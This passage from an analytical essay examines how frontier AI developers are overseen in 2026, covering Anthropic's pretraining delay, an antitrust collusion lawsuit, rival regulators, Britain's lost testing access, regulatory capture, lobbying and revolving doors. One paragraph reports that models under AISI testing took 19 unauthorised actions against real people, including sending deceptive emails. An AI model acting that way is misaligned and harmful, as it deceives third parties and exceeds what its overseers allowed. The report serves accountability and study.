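In the same essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

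Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to develop future ones. It had also paused the general release of some new models until it could improve the classifiers that block misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the 14-day wait from the release pause, though several headlines described the wait as a delay to a model's release. The limits on internal use are unusual and valuable because they cover the stage that outside overseers can see least.

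If the next model also reaches customers six weeks late, the delay could cost a firm like the one in the earlier examples about $390 million, assuming the model would add 5 per cent to revenue. No law requires the firm to give up that money.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day when training starts, and that the company decides for itself when its precautions are good enough. The post still accepts that something moved, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law made the voluntary promise more believable because it applied to a similar statement. METR's staff could make the January date more believable too, if they can see the training schedule and say publicly whether the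 company kept to it.

### The collusion lawsuit

Competitors would lose much less by slowing down together than alone, but agreements between competitors are legally suspect in the United States. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for companies to cooperate on slowing development. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in federal court in California, on behalf of paying customers nationwide.

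The plaintiffs argue that their subscriptions are worth less when companies agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes their complaint that the companies want to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

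Antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so the plaintiffs have to show that an agreement existed. Four executives praising an idea on the same day is thin evidence of one. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors cannot sustain such a case without facts that suggest an agreement. Companies may also jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would limit competition, and much of what the executives said in September was a request of that kind.

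If the companies did make an agreement, courts would probably not uphold it just because the companies said it was for safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence from a professional society of engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price on the grounds that cheap engineering leads to dangerous buildings. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that a private group could not decide otherwise. Narrow safety standards have a better chance in court than a general slowdown, because they restrict competition less and courts are used to industries writing them.

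Amodei had anticipated the problem, and his essay asked the government to mediate talks between companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. The White House accord, signed 11 days after the lawsuit, commits the same companies to regular meetings about safety standards, but a president's signature on a voluntary pledge does not exempt them from antitrust law. Lawyers will probably want the companies to avoid discussing release dates and the pace of research at those meetings.

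The plaintiffs accept restraint like Anthropic's six-week delay because the company acted alone. A waiting period that Congress imposed on every developer would also be safe from a collusion claim, since the companies would be obeying a law instead of an agreement. As evidence of collusion, the plaintiffs cite a July statement by senior staff at several developers, who wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

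## Rival overseers and company influence over them

In the White House accord, developers promised President Trump that they would hold meetings on safety standards. These meetings may please one part of the government and alarm another. In September Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

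The basic agency model has a single principal whose wishes stay the same. AI developers answer to many officials who disagree with each other, and the developers spend a lot of money trying to change what those officials want.

### An agent with several principals

A developer's freedom depends on whether its overseers have to act together or can act alone. Suppose the law on testing can change only if the president, the House and the Senate all agree. The president wants developers to test for 10 days, the House wants 40 and the Senate wants 60, and each prefers the requirement closest to its own number. A developer that tests for 10 days is safe from a stricter law, because the president will block any law that requires more. If it tested for only five, all three would prefer a law requiring 10. The developer therefore has to satisfy only the most lenient of the three, unless the other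 two can override a veto.

The result is different when each overseer can punish alone. A developer that sells the same model everywhere has to meet the strictest rule, and the expected penalties add up. In the earlier example, releasing a model a month early was worth about $277 million. A 10 per cent chance of a $2 billion European fine costs the firm $200 million on average, which is too little to deter it. If an American state also has a 5 per cent chance of winning $2 billion in court, the total rises to $300 million and the firm waits.

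Having several overseers can also weaken control. Each may leave the inspecting to the others, so that nobody does it. They may give incompatible orders, so that the agent has to disobey someone. One overseer may protect the agent from another's punishment.

Deborah Avant found a similar pattern in armies. *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994) compares how British and American forces adapted to fighting irregular opponents. The British army changed its methods during the Boer War and again in Malaya in the 1950s. The US Army in Vietnam kept fighting largely as it would have fought the Soviet Union, although President Kennedy had pressed it to take counterinsurgency seriously. Avant argues that the British army adapted because a cabinet normally controls Parliament, so officers faced united civilians. American officers answered to a president and a Congress with separate powers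 over money and promotions. Officers who disliked what the president wanted could hope for support in Congress, and forcing them to change would have done the president serious political harm.

The comparison rests on a few wars that differed in many ways. The rebels in Malaya came mostly from one ethnic minority and had no army next door to help them. John Nagl, in *Learning to Eat Soup with a Knife* (2002), also compared Malaya and Vietnam and attributed the difference mainly to the armies' cultures. Avant's mechanism is still plausible for companies, which can look for allies among officials much more openly than military officers can.

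### Washington, the states and Brussels

Anthropic found allies inside the administration that was punishing it. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that two months after the Pentagon blacklisted the company, the White House was writing guidance that would let agencies get around the ban and use Anthropic's new models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, shared his concern and helped reopen communication with Anthropic. A company in a dispute with the defence secretary is far more likely to get help from the Treasury than a general who has lost the secretary's confidence.

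The longest fight is over whether federal law should override, or preempt, state law. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order to thwart state AI regulation (Bloomberg Government, *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*, 2025). The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband money. But an executive order cannot repeal a state's law, so the administration needed Congress. After the White House published its legislative framework in March 2026, lobbyists said they would turn more of their attention to lawmakers, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026).

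In June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that states could still have regulated how people use or deploy a model. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would have become federal standards that state attorneys general could enforce. Development and deployment are hard to separate, because a test that a state requires before release takes place during development.

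Supporters of preemption reasonably complain that if a developer has to meet the strictest state's rule, one legislature sets policy for the whole country, including people who had no vote in choosing it. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. The invented example supports Carson's worry. States can act alone, whereas a federal law needs the House, the Senate and usually the president, so without state rules developers have to satisfy only the most lenient of those three. A federal minimum that lets states go further avoids this problem, and the main bills of late 2026 had moved to that position.

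In 2026, states did much of the enforcement. California, Florida and Alabama all took action against OpenAI under their own laws, and the November elections strengthened officials who want to do more. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won six more governorships and the attorney general's office in five more states.

Congressional committees also compete to oversee AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. A panel would gather expertise in one place. If oversight were split among several committees, a company would have more hearings to attend, but also more chairs who might be sympathetic to it.

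The European Commission can fine an American developer without the US government's approval. But Trump has threatened to retaliate against such fines, and if that makes the Commission hesitate to impose them, the expected penalty falls even though the legal maximum stays the same.

### Britain's lost access

In September 2026 two governments wanted incompatible things from the same developers. Until then AISI, Britain's testing institute, had routinely examined leading models before release. In June a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of a handful of organisations to examine Mythos and Fable early (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

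Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out. Three weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI released more models, and Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the request had been made.

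Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official as saying that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". This seems to conflict with the record of AISI, whose director, Henry de Zoete, told a Commons committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. American testers may have already finished with that model, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

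The administration said it wanted to secure American systems first, which is a legitimate aim, since a model that finds flaws in software may find them in the Pentagon's. The drawback is that a second set of testers catches some of what the first set misses. If American and British testers each independently overlooked a fifth of serious flaws, together they would overlook only one in 25. The real gain would be smaller, because testers who use similar methods overlook similar things.

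Anthropic appears to have followed the American request, as the agency model would predict. Refusing AISI brought no fine, whereas refusing Washington risked another export order like the one in June. A company could make that choice even if it valued AISI's work.

Access returned 17 days after Politico's report, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). AI minister Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for it, credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

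By December AISI was publishing results again. GPT-6.2 Astra had taken just over five hours to break into a simulated company network that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network was the hardest cybersecurity test AISI had made.

Parliament could give AISI a legal right to see models before they go on sale in Britain, and a company that refused could then lose access to the British market. But if the US government used export controls to forbid sharing, the company would have to break one country's law or stay out of Britain, and the American market is much larger. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that AISI rely less on privileged access. Other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, AISI's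 free testing software, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry's standard tool. A foreign government could not easily take away this influence.

### How an industry can change what its overseer wants

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million a year to each of five developers and costs each of 130 million households $5 a year. The rule does more harm than good, because households lose $650 million a year and developers gain only $500 million. But each developer can profitably spend millions defending it, while each household has little reason to fight over $5.

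Scholars call it capture when a regulator drifts towards serving the industry it regulates. In the agency model, capture closes the preference gap by bringing the overseer's preferences into line with the company's. The company then carries out every instruction, because the overseer asks only for what the company would have done anyway. A perfect compliance record could therefore result from either excellent oversight or complete capture.

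Few accusations of regulatory capture in AI meet the full standard that Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They complained that people diagnose capture too easily, often just because a rule suits an industry. Under their standard, the accuser must state what the public interest requires, in a form that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to plausibly cause a good part of it.

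### Money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of political committees fought over AI regulation in the congressional elections. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers | Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; others | Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
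| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected | At least 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Bores, who wrote New York's frontier safety law, lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in June, although the side supporting him spent more. The defeat looked like a warning to other legislators, but OpenAI's employees objected to it so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million.

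Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal filings in late October and found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Some candidates also disagreed with the groups that backed them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI rules.

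Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, gives different totals from a tracker of independent spending: $27.9 million for pro-industry groups and $44.4 million for groups that want tighter control. On both counts, the side favouring regulation spent more. Far larger sums from technology donors did not help much either. Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, but Democrats won nearly every statewide race there, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

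Leading the Future tried to weaken regulation, but the new Congress has not moved in that direction. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged strong AI legislation much more likely after the November vote. The group's campaign spending may not have been wasted, though, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and 41 senators can block them. If campaign money leads a committee to quietly drop a bill in 2027, the November results will have been a poor guide to its influence.

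### Lobbyists and private consultations

Spending on AI lobbying in the United States reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found in *Generative Influence* that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists were working on AI issues by early 2026. Anthropic alone spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 (Revolving Door Project, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, 2026), more than a third of the annual funding for the Commerce Department's AI testing office.

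Spending on this scale shows that companies are trying to influence their overseers, but not that they are succeeding. Anthropic's lobbying rose steeply in the months when the Pentagon was blacklisting it, yet the export order still followed in June.

The federal framework for reviewing models before release is probably the strongest candidate for capture. The administration discussed it with developers in August but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing. Her sources say the framework covers closed models but not those with downloadable weights. Smaller and open-weight developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" products from the large firms, which is the kind of advantage Stigler expected an industry's leaders to seek.

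The industry had also lobbied for a short review. Anyone who calls the cut from 90 days to 30 a sign of capture would have to explain why 90 days serves the public better, given what users lose by waiting. Some of the reported terms are unwelcome to the large companies. Axios reported that developers would have to limit their own employees' access to a model during the review, which would restrict internal use, an area outside overseers rarely reach. The policy could be partly captured or an ordinary compromise, and outsiders cannot tell which without its text and the companies' comments.

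### Changing jobs and sharing in the growth

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI safety institute, later joined Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined the company's board in February (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*, 2026). The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, counted 98 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic (*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, 2026). It searched for officials who had moved into the industry, and counted consultancies and investment firms as part of it. Readers would need to know how many officials went elsewhere to judge whether 98 is unusually high.

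In Britain, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying job at Anthropic in September while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. The government at first let him keep both posts, and Anthropic said he would stay out of any ARIA business that concerned the company. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford resigned from ARIA within days.

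Research on other agencies suggests that the prospect of a private job can make officials either stricter or more lenient. deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, studied 336 lawyers at the US securities regulator. Those who left for private practice had generally been more aggressive, which fits the idea that they were showing off their skill. But lawyers who went on to firms that defend clients against the regulator showed signs of leniency. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. AI testers may be more like the patent examiners, since they judge products from a few companies that are also their most likely next employers.

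Officials can also gain from the industry's growth without changing jobs. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, influenced his decisions on chip exports. The Democrats had published no findings by early December. Lutnick's department also runs the AI testing office and issued the export order against Anthropic.

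Whole governments have a stake as well. According to Hansard, Britain is putting £500 million directly into domestic AI firms. Its ministers also decide how strictly to regulate such firms. Trump set up his Super Intelligence Force to keep the United States dominant in AI, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By Carpenter and Moss's standard, an official who sincerely puts growth ahead of caution has not been captured, unless the industry brought about that preference. Oversight may be lax either way, but voters can remove the official at the next election, while a captured agency may stay captured under the next government.

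### Why overseers still need the companies

An overseer that kept its distance from every developer would know very little about them. Many of AISI's staff came from AI companies. MeriTalk reports that the White House removed Collin Burns from the American testing office over his past job at Anthropic. The office gained some independence from Anthropic but lost a leader who understood how developers work. Officials could instead have kept Burns out of decisions about Anthropic, though that would have excluded him from much of the office's work.

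Companies also sometimes ask for binding rules, as Anthropic has done. Ferguson suspects leading firms of "moat digging", or seeking rules that keep out competitors. In Stigler's theory, too, an industry's support for regulation is a warning sign.

The details of a proposal help to show whether a company's support for it is self-interested. A costly licence for every developer would do a lot to keep out newcomers, while a rule that falls on the largest developers and exempts small ones, as Anthropic's draft bill would, does little. Another sign is whether the company still supports a bill after legislators have removed the parts it liked. A self-interested request can still produce a good rule, so the motive is only a reason to read the text carefully.

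### Rules for the overseer

Legislators cannot watch an agency constantly, so they often control it by dictating how it makes decisions. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast made this argument in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987). An agency that has to announce a proposed rule, take comments and justify its choice with evidence cannot present legislators with a decision already made, because the people affected will have complained before the rule is final. Legislators can also use procedure to favour one side, for instance by deciding who has to prove what.

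Procedure alone does not prevent industry influence. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee 2006) examined more than 30 American rules and almost 1,700 comments on them. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction that businesses asked for, but not in the direction that other groups did. Businesses may have offered better evidence, or more of it. The Yackees could detect the pattern because the comments were public, and nobody could repeat their study on the August review framework because it lacks a comparable public record.

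Publishing findings lets outsiders catch a lenient or mistaken overseer. In Brazil, the federal government chose municipalities by lottery, audited how they spent federal money and published the results. Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, found that corrupt mayors were less likely to win re-election if the audit came out before the vote, especially where a local radio station could report it. Testers of AI models do not stand for election, so publication would have to affect them through ministers or through their own professional reputations.

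AISI set a good example of openness in the summer of 2026 when it disclosed that models it was testing had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. It had given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. Nolan reports that the institute is now building better controls. The American office has stopped publishing its reports, so the public would not learn of a similar mistake there unless someone else disclosed it.

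Hearings force officials to explain themselves in public, as the head of the export control bureau had to do in July over the order against Anthropic. But legislators are more eager to question their political opponents. *Divided Government and Congressional Investigations* (Kriner and Schwartz, 2008) found that investigations were more frequent and longer when different parties held Congress and the presidency. The new Democratic majorities should therefore bring much more scrutiny in 2027, some of it for partisan reasons. Committees also depend on officials turning up. In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026) that AISI took almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting.

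A regulator with its own income is harder to defund. A levy of 0.05 per cent on a developer with $68 billion in revenue would raise $34 million, more than three times the American testing office's budget. Industry fees already pay for most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's work and much of the Food and Drug Administration's. Congress renews the FDA's fees every five years, after the agency has negotiated with the companies, which gives the companies regular leverage. Setting the levy by a formula in permanent law would avoid that, but the agency's head could still decline the money. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve so that Congress cannot cut it off, but in 2025 the acting director whom Trump had installed declined to request the next instalment.

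Cooling-off periods restrict what officials may do after they leave government. American law already bars senior officials from lobbying their old department for a year. There is good evidence that contacts in government are valuable. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue when the senator left office. Clients had evidently been paying for access to the senator as well as for expertise. This finding is a stronger argument for banning officials from lobbying former colleagues than for banning them from taking any job in the industry.

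A longer ban on joining a developer at all would keep testers from going easy on a future employer, but it would also put off good recruits, because so few other employers need their skills. A government could pay departing testers during the ban. If ten left in one year, paying them $300,000 each would cost $3 million, nearly a third of the American office's current budget.
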